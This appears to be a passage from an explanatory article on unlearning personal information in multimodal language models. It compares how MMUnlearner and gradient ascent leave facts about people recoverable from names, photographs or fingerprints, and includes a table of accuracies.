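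The reversed questions are more informative. Before unlearning, the 8B model had answered questions about some facts correctly in both directions. After MMUnlearner changed the model's language part, it could still get from the person to the fact for 4% of these facts, and from the fact to the person for 60%. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, only the route from person to fact survived. Common attributes also survived more often than unique ones. Averaged over MMUnlearner's valid runs, at least one route still gave the right gender for everyone, but the right ID number for only 31% of people. A gender answer can be right by chance, so the ID number better measures what the model retains about the individual.

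These results are limited evidence about celebrities because the researchers froze the vision encoder while teaching the profiles, so everything the models learned about these people was in the language part. For someone like Robin Williams, the encoder may also have learned to recognize the face. Chew and colleagues' finding that real faces were much harder to unlearn than invented identities is another reason for caution.

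### One route closed, the other open

Huo and colleagues' experiments include both cases in a single model. They taught LLaVA-1.5-7B about the authors described in CLEAR, then made it unlearn some of them using only questions about photographs. The figures for photographs are accuracies, and those for text measure word overlap with the correct answers.

| Method | Photographs, forgotten authors | Text, forgotten authors | Photographs, other authors | Text, other authors |
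|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.3% | 0.367 | 54.0% | 0.352 |
| Gradient ascent | 57.4% | 0.153 | 52.4% | 0.176 |
| MMUnlearner | 36.2% | 0.348 | 46.6% | 0.338 |

After gradient ascent, the model mostly stopped answering text questions about the authors it was meant to forget but could still identify them from photographs, even though the training used only images. Its text answers about the other authors were damaged just as badly, so the training had probably harmed its ability to answer text questions rather than its knowledge of particular people. A developer who tested only with names would think the model had forgotten the authors, but a user with a photograph could still identify most of those it had known.

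MMUnlearner did the reverse. The model lost much of its ability to recognize the forgotten authors but kept nearly all of its textual knowledge about them. This protects a stranger photographed in the street if nobody can find their name another way. It doesn't protect a person whose name the user already knows, and a caption or an image search often supplies the name.

The part of the model that a method changes also doesn't determine whether the method blocks recall from names or from images. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, applying MMUnlearner to the vision part of LLaVA-1.5-13B left 74% of the known facts recoverable from names and 54% from images. The loss on text-only questions is unexplained, since they don't use the vision encoder.

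Testing each kind of input separately can also understate how much the model still knows. After MMUnlearner changed the language part of Qwen3-VL-2B, the model could still recall 25% of the facts it had known about five removed people when given their names, 55% when given their faces and 41% when given their fingerprints. These facts only partly overlapped, so someone who tried all three could recover 71%.
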